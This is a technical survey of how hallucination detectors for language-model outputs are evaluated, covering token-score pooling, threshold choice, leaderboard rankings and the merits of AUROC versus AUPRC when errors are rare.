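No pooling rule can find an error that doesn't show up in the token scores. One RAGTruth response confidently explains how to bake hard-boiled eggs in an oven, which its source passages never mention. Perplexity and Lowest Span Confidence both put it near the 1st percentile of risk. With a cut-off that wrongly flagged 10% of clean responses, Lowest Span Confidence caught 9.4% of the hallucinations that models had written with high confidence, about as many as flagging responses at random would have caught.

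A better token score can matter more than a better pooling rule. On FELM, a set of 847 open-ended responses, Qiao and colleagues also tested entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over all possible next tokens. A simple average of entropy over the response scored 63.2, compared with 59.6 for Lowest Span Confidence.

### Where the signal sits in a false span

The right span width depends partly on whether all the tokens in a false span look suspicious. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, tested this on RAGTruth responses from four open models and found that the first hallucinated token is easier to detect than the later ones. Entropy and perplexity separated first tokens from correct tokens with an AUROC near 80, but for later tokens in the same span the AUROC was only slightly above 50. The median span was six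 to eight tokens long.

A likely reason is that each token depends on the ones before it. A model that invents a trip to Buenos Aires may give "Buenos" a low probability, but once it has written that word, "Aires" is almost certain.

Averaging over an entire false span can therefore also dilute the signal. If the first of eight false tokens scores 0.9 and the other seven score 0.1, the average is 0.2. The one-word minimum still did worst of all on RAGTruth, even though this dilution seems to favour taking the maximum. The two results are compatible because Snel and Oh compared first false tokens with correct tokens in general, whereas taking the maximum means distinguishing the first false token from the oddest correct tokens in every clean response. Snel and Oh also found that the strength of the first-token signal varied greatly between responses.

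A trained detector can learn from labels on every false token, so its scores need not drop after the first one. The detector introduced in *RAGognizer* attaches a small network to the middle layer of a language model and trains the two together on token labels. Like *CORTEX*, it scores a response by its highest token score. On the HDM-Bench dataset, it is slightly better than another detector, HallucinationProbes, at telling false tokens from correct ones (77.0 against 76.4), but worse at telling hallucinated responses from clean ones (72.7 against 76.3).

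Stray high scores would produce this pattern. A few of them hardly affect a comparison over thousands of tokens, but when a response's score is the maximum of its token scores, one is enough to make a clean response look hallucinated. The rival's advantage could also come from how errors are distributed, since a token-level score gives more weight to long false spans.

Detectors can also learn features that suit a particular pooling rule. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, Fujikawa and Sato (2026) compute many features for each token and take the maximum of each feature separately, so evidence from different parts of the response can count together. On long answers from two models, taking the maximum matched or beat averaging. On short questions, the detector was competitive with a method that needs several sampled answers to each question, and it added a median of 0.5% to the response time.

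*HALT* (2026), a detector that reads a response's token probabilities as a time series, does best when it averages the top 15% of positions, a rule between the mean and the maximum. On its validation data, this beat the mean by 1.8 points and the maximum by 2.4, measured by F1 averaged over the classes. Any share from 5% to 50% came within 0.8 points of that result. These differences are far smaller than the 20-point difference in the RAGTruth ablation, perhaps because a trained network can adapt its features to whichever rule combines them.

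### The same choice for sentences in a summary

Detectors for summaries often pool sentence scores instead of token scores. Laban and colleagues split the text into sentences first because their underlying model could miss an unsupported sentence when given the whole text. Given a full document and a three-sentence summary, it gave a 91% probability that the document supported the summary, although the last sentence had no support. The detector in *SummaC* instead compares sentences in pairs, keeps the strongest support score for each summary sentence, and averages those scores, which gives the same summary 0.67.

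Padding can raise an average of this kind. If the summariser added three sentences copied from the document, each scoring 0.99, the summary's average score would rise from 0.67 to 0.83, while its minimum would stay at 0.04 because the unsupported sentence would still be there.

Taking the strongest support for each sentence creates the opposite length effect, because a longer document gives an unsupported sentence more chances of an accidental match. Errors may then look better supported than they are. Laban and colleagues recognised that extreme scores were noisy and built a second version of the detector that relies on them less. It sorts all the support scores for a summary sentence into 50 bins and learns how much weight to give each bin, but it still averages over the summary's sentences. This version reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4%, five points above earlier work. Laban and colleagues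 also tried other ways of combining scores in the simpler version, but kept the maximum for each sentence followed by the mean across sentences.

Those results date from 2021, but later work uses the same two steps. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) retrieve the passages most similar to each summary sentence, take the highest support score among them, and average these scores over the summary. They also rewrote summaries in seven ways meant to preserve the meaning, such as swapping in synonyms or simplifying the sentences, and the scores from all six metrics they tested changed to some degree.

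That instability is a reason to take the mean, which would smooth out the swings, rather than the minimum, which would pass on the worst of them. But equal weights may not be best for long documents. Mujahid and colleagues cite Zhong and Litman, who detected inconsistencies better when they took account of a text's structure in combining sentence scores.

Splitting a summary into sentences can matter more than the choice of average. *PlainQAFact* (2025), which checks plain-language summaries of medical research, reached an AUROC of 96.4 when it scored one sentence at a time and 84.7 when it scored the whole summary.

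### Choosing a rule on held-out data

The best pooling rule varies with the task, so an evaluator has to test several on labelled responses similar to those the detector will judge. The labels should match what the evaluator wants to measure. If one false claim makes a response fail, people should label responses under the any-error rule, and the evaluator can then check which pooling rule best separates the failures from the rest. If the aim is to estimate how much of the text is false, the natural label is the share of false tokens, and averaging the token scores is a more plausible starting point.

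The evaluator should choose the rule on one part of the labelled data and measure its accuracy on another. Trying ten rules and reporting the best result on the same responses would make the best rule look more accurate than it is, because some of its lead would be luck. It also helps to repeat the comparison among responses of similar length, as Qiao and colleagues did, and separately for each generator. The evaluator then chooses the cut-off as a separate step.

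Testing can turn up rules that nobody would have picked in advance. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* reports an experiment on maths problems that GPT-4o-mini had answered wrongly. The model wrote ten new solutions to each, and a detector chose the one with the lowest pooled error score. Only the pooling rule changed:

| How the detector chose among ten solutions | Correct solutions chosen |
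|---|---|
| Mean over all tokens | 31.8% |
| Mean of the worst 10% of tokens | 34.3% |
| Lowest token score | 35.2% |

For comparison, the most common answer was correct 25.8% of the time, and at least one of the ten solutions was correct 56.4% of the time. The winning rule is strange because it uses only the token the detector rates safest, not the tokens most likely to be wrong. Its lead is also tiny. The published percentages all fit a test of 236 cases, and if that was the size, the rule chose two more correct solutions than the worst-10% rule. An evaluator should see the result repeated on new problems before relying on it.

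Changing the pooling rule can easily reorder detectors. The minimum token probability beats perplexity by 13 points on average on the short questions but loses by more than 4 on RAGTruth, although both use the same probabilities. The 20-point effect of changing one average is larger than the 12-point gap between HHEM and HDM-2-3B in *RAGognizer*'s comparison. When a paper compares two detectors that use different pooling rules, the difference in their results may therefore come as much from the rules as from the token scores.

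When a detector acts as the judge, the choice between mean and maximum can also change which generator looks safer. Suppose Model A writes 100 responses of 200 tokens. Ten contain the 4-token false span from the earlier example, and every other token scores 0.05. Model B also writes 100 responses, all of them correct, but every token scores 0.10. If each response's score is the mean of its token scores, A averages 0.052 and B averages 0.10, so B looks about twice as risky. Changing the cut-off can't fix this, because A's false responses score only 0.067, and any cut-off low enough to flag them also flags every response from B. If each response's score is the maximum instead, a cut-off of 0.5 correctly flags A's ten false responses and none of B's.

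The maximum token score would be the wrong choice if the models differed mainly in response length. Longer responses have more tokens that could get a stray high score, so the model that writes them would look worse even if both models were flawless. If the two rules put different models first, people need to read some of the flagged responses to find out which rule is wrong.

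## Setting the threshold for what counts as an error

Once every response has a score, the evaluator has to choose a cut-off, and that choice can change which generator ranks first.

Suppose two models, A and B, summarise the same articles, and a detector scores each summary from 0 (unsupported by the article) to 1 (fully consistent with it).

| | Below 0.5 | From 0.5 to 0.8 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
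| Model A | 5% | 20% | 75% |
| Model B | 8% | 4% | 88% |

With a cut-off of 0.5, A has an error rate of 5% and B has one of 8%. With a cut-off of 0.8, A's rate is 25% and B's is 12%. B writes more very bad summaries, which score below 0.5, but A writes many more doubtful ones, which score between 0.5 and 0.8. If the scores in that range are evenly spread, the ranking reverses at a cut-off of about 0.56, only slightly above 0.5.

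People can find out which cut-off is right by reading some of the doubtful summaries, those scoring between 0.5 and 0.8, but they can't tell from the scores alone. Suppose every summary below 0.5 contains an error, none above 0.8 does, and the share of doubtful summaries with an error is the same for both models. Model A then makes more errors than model B if that share is above about 19%.

### Detectors whose ROC curves cross

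The ranking of detectors can also change with the threshold for flagging a response. A detector that flags responses more readily catches more errors but raises more false alarms. The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate at each threshold, and AUROC is the area under that curve. When two detectors' curves cross, the better detector depends on how many false alarms the user can accept.

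| | Recall at a 1% false positive rate | Recall at a 20% false positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector X | 40% | 60% | 0.74 |
| Detector Y | 20% | 90% | 0.87 |

(The areas assume that each curve runs straight between these points and the corners of the graph.)

A company whose chatbot withholds every flagged answer could hardly accept a false positive rate of 20%, because it would lose one in five of its correct answers. At a rate of 1%, Detector X catches twice as many errors as Detector Y. A publisher whose staff check each flagged claim might accept 20%, and at that rate Y catches far more errors than X. The two detectors catch the same number of errors at a false positive rate of about 9%.

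Y is well ahead on AUROC, but AUROC averages recall over every false positive rate from 0% to 100%. Four-fifths of that range is above 20%, and neither of these users would want a false positive rate that high.

Recall at a stated false positive rate is a better measure for a user with a fixed tolerance for false alarms. To calculate it at a rate of 1%, the evaluator takes responses that people have judged free of errors and finds the cut-off at which the detector flags 1% of them. The evaluator then measures the share of known errors that the detector flags at that cut-off. The 9.4% given earlier for Lowest Span Confidence is its recall at a false positive rate of 10%.

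This measure needs a lot of data, because the cut-off depends on the few sound responses with the most suspicious scores. With 200 sound responses, two of them determine the 1% cut-off. With 2,000, 20 of them do, and the actual false positive rate could still be from about 0.6% to 1.4%.

### Tuned and shared thresholds

Researchers who compare detectors of factual errors can tune a threshold for each dataset or use one threshold throughout. Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022) tried both in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*. Their benchmark, AggreFact, combines nine collections of summaries that people had checked for consistency with the original news articles, which come from CNN/DM and XSum.

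In one setting, each detector had a separate threshold for each dataset and each generation of summarisation model, chosen on validation data (labelled examples set aside for tuning). In the other, each detector had a single threshold. The table gives balanced accuracy on summaries from the benchmark's newest models, including BART and T5.

| Detector | CNN/DM, tuned | CNN/DM, shared | XSum, tuned | XSum, shared |
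|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | 70.3% | 61.0% | 67.0% | 65.0% |
| QuestEval | 63.7% | 70.2% | 61.6% | 59.5% |
| SummaC-ZS | 63.3% | 64.0% | 56.1% | 56.4% |
| QAFactEval | 61.6% | 67.8% | 65.9% | 63.9% |
| DAE | 59.4% | 65.4% | 73.1% | 70.2% |

SummaC-Conv is the version of Laban and colleagues' detector that sorts support scores into bins. On CNN/DM it falls from first place to last, and QuestEval moves into first. On XSum the ranking stays the same.

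The threshold can't explain the whole change on CNN/DM. Tang and colleagues also tested a ChatGPT prompt that asks directly for a verdict, so there is no threshold to set. Its balanced accuracy on CNN/DM still differs by about 10 points between the two sets of results (66.2% and 56.3%), probably because the tuned results average over the separate datasets, while the shared-threshold results pool all the summaries.

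The tuned thresholds are better evidence that one threshold doesn't suit both sources. For every detector, the average threshold was higher on CNN/DM than on XSum. XSum summaries rephrase their articles more, so even accurate ones tend to get low consistency scores. CNN/DM summaries stay closer to the original wording, and a small departure may be an error. A threshold between the two would tend to flag accurate XSum summaries and miss errors in CNN/DM ones.

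Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) made a cleaner comparison in *MiniCheck*. Their benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, combines ten datasets of claims, mostly written by language models and all labelled by people. In the main results, they set each detector's threshold at the midpoint of its score range, usually 0.5. In an appendix, they tuned the threshold for each dataset on its validation data. Both sets of results are averages over the same ten datasets.

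| Detector | Midpoint threshold | Tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 74.7% | 75.1% |
| AlignScore | 70.4% | 72.2% |
| SummaC-ZS | 67.9% | 70.4% |
| QAFactEval | 66.5% | 69.4% |
| DAE | 64.9% | 68.5% |
| SummaC-Conv | 62.1% | 71.3% |

Tuning raises SummaC-Conv by 9.2 points and moves it past three other detectors. On one of the ten datasets, Factcheck-GPT, it rises from 53.4%, barely better than guessing, to 74.3%. Its scores evidently separated errors from sound claims fairly well, but 0.5 was the wrong threshold. MiniCheck-FT5, the researchers' own detector, stays first among the specialised detectors, though its lead over SummaC-Conv shrinks from 12.6 points to 3.8.

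Tang, Laban and Durrett preferred the midpoint because they wanted detectors that work on new tasks without tuning. Their main results are therefore the right ones for someone who will leave a detector's settings alone. The tuned results are more relevant to anyone who can label examples from their own task.

They also note that most detectors give scores near the ends of the range, so small changes to the threshold have little effect. Such changes should also have little effect on rankings of generators. Models A and B change places only because so many of A's scores are in the middle of the range.

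### Newer detectors and hidden thresholds

Many newer detectors are general-purpose language models that give a verdict instead of a score, and how strict they are depends partly on the prompt. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, tested several of them on four datasets. With one prompt, Llama-3.3 70B had an average balanced accuracy of 74.4% and Qwen-2.5 72B had 67.4%. With another, Qwen led 75.3% to 73.2%. A prompt can also change how a model reasons, so strictness may only partly explain the reversal. None of these detectors averaged above 78% with any prompt.

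Other recent comparisons report AUROC, which needs no threshold, but the ranking of detectors still varies between datasets. In *RAGognizer*'s tests, a larger version of MiniCheck beats the open version of HHEM on three of four datasets but loses on RAGTruth, 63.1 to 71.7. According to Tamber and colleagues, Vectara used RAGTruth's training data to build HHEM, which may explain why HHEM does better there.

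AUROC can also reveal the problem with a shared threshold. *RAGognizer* includes two detectors based on DeBERTa-v3. One uses the estimated chance that the source contradicts an answer, and the other uses the estimated chance that the source supports it. The tests cover three situations: the source agrees with common knowledge, contradicts it, or is missing. The detectors' AUROC scores are less than 3 points apart within each situation, but they are 73.0 and 83.7 over all the answers together.

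Most of that gap must come from comparing errors in one situation with correct answers in another. The contradiction score seems to be higher in some situations than in others, whether or not the answer is right, so a single cut-off would work badly across all three.

A detector evaluated with a threshold-free metric such as AUROC may still rely on a threshold internally. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 87.89 on answers from Llama 2 13B. Its final detector is trained on answers with tags marking unsupported names, numbers and other entities, and a chosen cut-off on a support score determines which entities are tagged.

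### How Vectara's leaderboard changed

Vectara has kept its leaderboard's cut-off at an HHEM score of 0.5 while changing much of the rest of the test. It excludes refusals from the hallucination rate and separately reports the share of articles each model summarised.

In August 2025, Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* ranked Finix-S1-32B first, with a hallucination rate of 0.6%, followed by Gemini-2.0-Flash at 0.7% and o3-mini-high at 0.8%. The test had about 1,000 articles, so only about one summary separated each model from the next. If one summary had scored 0.51 instead of 0.49, two of the models could have tied or changed places.

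Later that year Vectara replaced the articles with more than 7,700 new ones, some as long as 32,000 tokens. It also wrote a new prompt that limits each summary to 20% of the article's length. Gemini-2.5-flash-lite now had the lowest rate, 3.3%, and models from Mistral, DeepSeek and IBM were close behind. Gemini-3-pro, which Google had just released, had a rate of 13.6% and missed the top 25. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4 were all above 10%.

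None of the three leaders from August is among the new leaders Vectara names, but other models may not have overtaken all of them, because Vectara didn't retest models it thought were no longer in wide use. The models it did retest summarized different articles this time, so any change in their order comes from a new test.

The detector has changed as well. The August 2025 leaderboard used HHEM-2.1, while the 2026 one, last updated in May, uses HHEM-2.3, according to DEV.co's *hallucination leaderboard* page. Vectara had already rebuilt the leaderboard in 2024, when it introduced *HHEM 2.1*. A cut-off of 0.5 may be stricter on one version than on another, so keeping the number fixed doesn't guarantee the same standard.

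### Which mistakes count as hallucinations

The definition of an error is also a threshold, even when people apply it and no detector is involved. Bao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FaithBench*, asked annotators to grade hallucinations in 750 summaries, written by ten models from the same 75 passages. There were three grades:

- An unwanted hallucination contradicts the passage, or adds something that is neither in it nor true.
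- A benign hallucination isn't in the passage but is supported by common knowledge or reasoning, so a reader would accept it.
- A questionable hallucination is one that reasonable people might not call a hallucination at all.

If an article says only that a library opened in 1934, a summary that adds "during the Great Depression" contains a benign hallucination. Each summary takes the grade of its worst passage, and questionable ranks as worse than benign.

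The table gives hallucination rates for five of the ten models, with each model's rank among all ten in brackets.

| Model | Unwanted only | Unwanted or questionable | All three grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.0% (1) | 53.3% (1) | 66.7% (2) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.0% (2) | 53.3% (1) | 61.3% (1) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 48.0% (3) | 54.7% (3) | 68.0% (3) |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 48.0% (3) | 61.3% (4) | 82.7% (7) |
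| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 56.0% (6) | 64.0% (5) | 69.3% (4) |

Counting the milder grades moves Claude-3.5-Sonnet from joint third to seventh, because 21% of its summaries contain a benign hallucination and nothing worse. Gemini-1.5-Flash moves from sixth to fourth. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo also change places, but only three or four summaries separate them in either ranking. Bao and colleagues chose passages on which automatic detectors had disagreed, so all the rates are higher than they would be for ordinary summaries.

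Annotators also agreed less on the milder grades. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, Bao and colleagues measured 0.75 when they considered only consistent and unwanted summaries. Agreement was 0.58 when they added questionable summaries as a separate class and grouped benign ones with the consistent ones. Both figures are from after the annotators discussed their disagreements. Before that, agreement was sometimes as low as 0.

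Whether benign hallucinations should count depends on the task. A reader of a news digest may welcome a little background, but a lawyer summarising a witness statement needs to know that every detail came from the witness. Vectara's new prompt tells models not to use their internal knowledge, so even a true addition breaks that test's instructions.

### FaithJudge

Tamber and colleagues' FaithJudge uses human annotations like these to guide a language model. Before the model judges a new summary, it receives other summaries of the same article in which people have marked and graded the hallucinations. With o3-mini-high as the judge, FaithJudge reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0% on FaithBench, compared with 68.8% for the best result without annotated examples.

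That test left out the summaries with milder grades, but Tamber and colleagues also published the judge's verdicts on them.

| Human grade | Summaries | Share FaithJudge flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 396 | 81% |
| Questionable | 67 | 57% |
| Benign | 84 | 40% |
| Consistent | 203 | 13% |

FaithJudge gives only a yes or no, and its implicit threshold falls among the milder grades. If all three grades count as errors, its balanced accuracy on these summaries drops to about 79%. Tamber and colleagues also found that adding annotated examples made the judge flag more of the true errors and slightly more of the consistent summaries, so adding examples works partly like lowering the threshold.

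The choice of judge model also changes how strict the scoring is. Tamber and colleagues used the FaithJudge method with three models to check the same 511 responses from Gemini-2.0-Flash. One judge found hallucinations in 31 of them, another in 52 and the third in 71.

Tamber and colleagues compared leaderboards by counting inversions, which are pairs of models that two rankings put in opposite orders. FaithBench's ten models make 45 pairs. FaithJudge's ranking had 6 inversions relative to the human ranking that counts all three grades, and Vectara's HHEM leaderboard had 16.

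The *FaithBench* paper's results are more favorable to Vectara. The paper lists the leaderboard's order of the same ten models, which has only 5 inversions against the paper's own ranking for all three grades. The two papers combine the annotators' labels differently, and they may have used different versions of the leaderboard. FaithBench also puts HHEM at a disadvantage, because disagreements among a set of detectors that included HHEM determined which articles the benchmark contains. The evidence that FaithJudge ranks generators better is therefore weaker than the evidence that it judges individual summaries better.

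On FaithJudge's own leaderboard, Gemini-2.0-Flash has a hallucination rate of 10.2% and o3-mini-high 12.5%, compared with 0.7% and 0.8% on Vectara's original leaderboard. Much of the gap probably comes from the material, since FaithJudge's test uses only sources that had already proved difficult and includes tasks other than summarising. The two models are in the same order on both leaderboards. In the later results on the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), Gemini-2.5-Flash has the lowest rate at 6.26%, just ahead of Gemini-2.5-Pro at 6.65%. If the test still had 511 responses, that is a difference of two responses.

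### Choosing a cut-off in advance

An evaluator who chooses the cut-off after seeing the results can often choose which model looks safer. Model A's developer could report error rates at a cut-off of 0.5, and Model B's developer could report them at 0.8. Both sets of figures would be correct, but each developer's own model would look safer at the cut-off it chose.

To prevent this, the evaluator should fix the cut-off before running the test. The evaluator should first write down what counts as an error, including whether harmless additions do. People then apply that definition to a separate set of outputs similar to those the models will produce in use. The similarity matters because, based on the AggreFact thresholds, a cut-off tuned on CNN/DM summaries would be too strict for XSum.

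The evaluator uses these labels to choose a cut-off that meets a stated aim, such as flagging at most 5% of sound responses, and then keeps it fixed. Without labels, the detector's default cut-off is a reasonable choice, provided the evaluator commits to it in advance. In that case, a detector like MiniCheck-FT5, whose accuracy hardly depended on tuning, is safer than one like SummaC-Conv.

A cut-off fixed in advance can still be wrong for some readers, so the evaluator should also publish the full curve. For detectors, this is the ROC curve. For generators, it is the error rate at every possible cut-off, which takes no extra testing because the scores already exist. If one model has a lower error rate at every cut-off, the choice of cut-off doesn't affect the ranking. If the curves cross, as they do for Models A and B at about 0.56, readers can see which model makes fewer errors at the cut-off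 they need.

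## Measuring precision when errors are rare

When errors are much rarer in use than in testing, a detector with a fixed threshold can be right about most of its flags in the test and wrong about most of them in use. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) looked at eleven evaluations of tools that detect attacks or other abnormal behaviour in AI agents. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share. A company checking its agents' ordinary work would probably find a far smaller share.

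### How prevalence changes precision

If π is the prevalence of errors, R the detector's recall and F its false positive rate, the detector correctly flags a share πR of all items and wrongly flags a share (1 − π)F. It follows that

precision = πR ÷ (πR + (1 − π)F)

The table applies this to a detector with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%.

| Prevalence | Errors flagged per 10,000 items | False alarms per 10,000 items | Precision |
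|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 2% |

The detector is the same in every row. As errors become rarer, it has fewer to find, but the number of false alarms hardly changes once nearly all the items are error-free.

The same formula can be written as a ratio:

correct flags per false alarm = (errors per non-error) × (R ÷ F)

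Here R ÷ F is 18. At 1% prevalence there is one error for every 99 non-errors, so the detector makes 18 correct flags for every 99 false alarms. For half of its flags to be right, R ÷ F would have to be 99. Raising recall to 100% would increase precision only to 17%, so the false positive rate would have to fall, from 5% to about 0.9% if recall stayed the same.

A detector that never flags anything can score higher on plain accuracy than one that does, as in the earlier example of 1,000 claims. Compared with never flagging, each correct flag adds one right verdict and each false alarm removes one, so flagging improves accuracy only if more than half of the flags are right.

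Results in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* show how well a detector that flags almost nothing can score. On error-free solutions to maths problems from the Math-500 set, the small model Qwen3-0.6B scores 98.9 out of 100 before any training as a detector and 94.8 after it. On solutions that contain hallucinations, training raises its score from 9.9 to 63.6. The untrained version would have the higher average score over all solutions if fewer than about 7% of them contained a hallucination.

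### Two detectors that change places

Suppose Detector X has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 10%, while Detector Y has a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 1%. Both check 10,000 claims, of which 200 (2%) are errors.

| | Detector X | Detector Y |
|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged | 190 | 140 |
| False alarms | 980 | 98 |
| Balanced accuracy | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| Precision | 16% | 59% |
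| F1 | 0.28 | 0.64 |

Detector X scores higher than detector Y on balanced accuracy, but Y scores higher on precision and on F1, which combines precision and recall. Changing the metric therefore strictly reverses their ranking, though this ranking compares detectors rather than generators.

Y has higher precision than X at any prevalence of errors, because its ratio of recall to false positive rate is 70 and X's is 9.5. But Y has the higher F1 only when errors make up less than about 19% of the claims. If half the claims in a test set were errors, X would lead on F1 as well (0.93 against 0.82).

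Each measure implies how bad a missed error is compared with a false alarm. Plain accuracy treats them as equally bad. Balanced accuracy gives the 200 errors as much total weight as the 9,800 non-errors, so one missed error counts as much as 49 false alarms. X finds 50 more errors than Y but raises 882 more false alarms, or about 18 for each extra error. Someone who would accept 18 needless checks to catch one more error should choose X. That many checks are easy to justify for drug doses but hard to justify for the publication dates of novels.

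A similar reversal appears in *Fusion Under Component Failure* (Singh, Verma and colleagues, 2026), which compares a single detector of AI-generated images with an ensemble of several detectors on 1,000 real and 1,000 synthetic faces. Both were 94.7% accurate, and the ensemble had a slightly higher F1 (0.948 against 0.944). But the ensemble wrongly flagged 66 real faces, while the single detector flagged only 7. If 1% of images were synthetic and the error rates stayed the same, precision would be 13% for the ensemble and 57% for the single detector.

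The 57% is a rough estimate because it rests on only 7 false alarms. The true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 76%, which is still well above the ensemble's. The images themselves are a larger source of doubt. Singh and colleagues found that the real and synthetic faces had different compression settings, so a detector could tell them apart by compression alone.

### The case for AUPRC

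AUPRC uses precision, so it changes if non-errors become ten times as common, while AUROC stays the same because it compares errors with non-errors. Many researchers conclude that AUPRC is the better measure when errors are rare.

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) made an influential case for the precision-recall plot, the curve that AUPRC summarises, in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. They simulated classifiers on 1,000 positives, first with 1,000 negatives and then with 10,000. One classifier found half of the positives at a false positive rate of 16%, so it raised 160 false alarms in the first test and 1,600 in the second. Its precision fell from about 75% to 25%, but its ROC curve was the same in both tests.

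Their simulation also included two classifiers with the same AUROC, 0.8, but different AUPRCs. One ranked many positives at the very top, and the other mixed positives with negatives there.

They then tested five tools that search for the genes of microRNAs, short molecules that regulate other genes. In a set of candidates from a worm's genome, only 111 of 13,555 were real. RNAmicro had the best AUROC, 0.886, but its AUPRC was 0.054. MiRFinder had the best AUPRC, 0.106, with an AUROC of 0.772. An AUPRC of 0.106 is still low, although guessing would score only 0.008. A reader who saw only RNAmicro's AUROC could easily expect its list of candidates to be worth testing in a laboratory, but the list would be mostly false alarms.

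### The case against preferring it by default

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, proved that rarity alone is not a reason to prefer AUPRC. They began by writing the two measures in the same form. Let t be the score of a true error, F(t) the false positive rate with the threshold at t, and A(t) the share of all items that score above t. Averaging over all the true errors gives

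AUROC = 1 − average of F(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of F(t) ÷ A(t)

Apart from the fixed factor 1 − π, the only difference is the division by A(t). Few items score above a high threshold, so A(t) is small there and a false alarm counts for more. AUROC gives false alarms the same weight at every threshold.

McDermott and colleagues then asked what happens when a detector corrects one small mistake, by swapping an error with the non-error ranked just above it. They proved that every such swap raises AUROC by the same amount, while AUPRC rises more for swaps nearer the top. For example, suppose a detector ranks 100 responses from most to least suspicious and two of them contain errors. (AUPRC here is the average of the precision at each error's position.)

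| Positions of the two errors | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd and 50th | 0.750 | 0.270 |
| 1st and 50th | 0.755 | 0.520 |
| 2nd and 49th | 0.755 | 0.270 |

Moving the first error up one place nearly doubles AUPRC, while doing the same for the second adds less than 0.001. Whether the first change is worth that much more depends on how people use the ranking. The calculation does not depend on errors being rare.

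Their third result concerns fairness between groups. Suppose positives are much more common in one group than in another, and the scores for the second group are accurate probabilities. The correction that raises AUPRC most will then almost certainly be within the first group. McDermott and colleagues ran a simulation in which 5% of one group and 1% of the other were positives, repeatedly making whichever small change most improved the overall measure. Choosing changes by AUROC improved the ranking within both groups about equally, while choosing them by AUPRC favoured the 5% group and, in one version, made the ranking within the 1% group worse.

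The evidence from real data is weaker. On four public datasets, the effect was mixed where the groups had similar rates and mild elsewhere. It did grow with the gap between the groups. Hallucination detection could show the same effect. If a model gets 20% of legal questions wrong and 1% of questions about drug doses, choosing a detector by AUPRC could favour one that works well on law and poorly on doses.

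McDermott and colleagues found 424 papers that state the general preference for AUPRC. Of these, 167 cite no source for the claim, and another 135 cite only papers that don't make it. The advice still appears in recent work. *VAE-Inf* (2026) cites Saito and Rehmsmeier for it, and *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), a guide to choosing metrics, calls the precision-recall curve "often more informative" when one class is rare.

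### Choosing between the two

The two papers disagree less than you would expect from their titles. Saito and Rehmsmeier are right that a high AUROC is little help in predicting how many flags will be correct. But as McDermott and colleagues correctly point out, this is a problem with interpreting a single score, and it doesn't make AUPRC better for choosing between two detectors.

McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC when nobody knows yet how people will use the detector, when missing an error has very serious consequences, or when the detector has to serve several groups fairly. They recommend AUPRC when false alarms are expensive and fairness between groups is not a concern, such as when a laboratory can afford to test only the most promising drug candidates.

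When errors are rare, staff often have time to review only the highest-ranked responses. If 1% of responses contain an error and staff can read 2% of them, only the top 2% of the ranking matters, and AUPRC gives that region more weight than AUROC does. But the evaluator can then measure precision and recall in the top 2% directly, which is more useful here than either AUPRC or AUROC.

Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, suggest another option, which is to calculate only the area under the ROC curve up to a false positive rate of 10%. In their simulations, this partial area separated classifiers that differed at the top of the ranking, and it didn't change with prevalence. A 10% limit is still high when errors are very rare. At 1% prevalence, it allows about ten false alarms for every error,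 even if the detector finds every error, so the evaluator should set a much lower limit.

### Finding the token where a hallucination begins

In a recent study of hallucinated spans, two detectors rank in opposite order under AUROC and AUPRC. In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) trained detectors to find the first token of each hallucinated span from a language model's internal activations. Their main test set consists of answers from the small model SmolLM2, in which 265 of 10,985 tokens (2.4%) begin a hallucination.

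Their baseline, a simple neural network (an MLP), classifies each token separately. Their BERT-CRF detector processes the whole sequence and accounts for which labels can follow one another. They also rebuilt an earlier detector by Ogasa and Arase, which uses the model's attention patterns.

| Detector | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Ogasa and Arase | 0.931 | 0.371 |
| MLP | 0.900 | 0.330 |
| BERT-CRF | 0.895 | 0.362 |
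| Guessing | 0.500 | 0.024 |

The MLP has a higher AUROC than the BERT-CRF but a lower AUPRC. The MLP flags roughly 320 tokens, about 100 of them correctly, so it finds 39% of the first tokens with a precision of 32%. The BERT-CRF flags roughly 110, about 60 of them correctly, so it finds 23% with a precision of 54%. The BERT-CRF has the higher AUPRC because it is more reliable among the tokens it scores as most suspicious.

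Gupta and Buscaldi use AUPRC as their main measure because first tokens are so rare. Their BERT-CRF beats the MLP on AUPRC, but Ogasa and Arase's detector ranks first on both measures.

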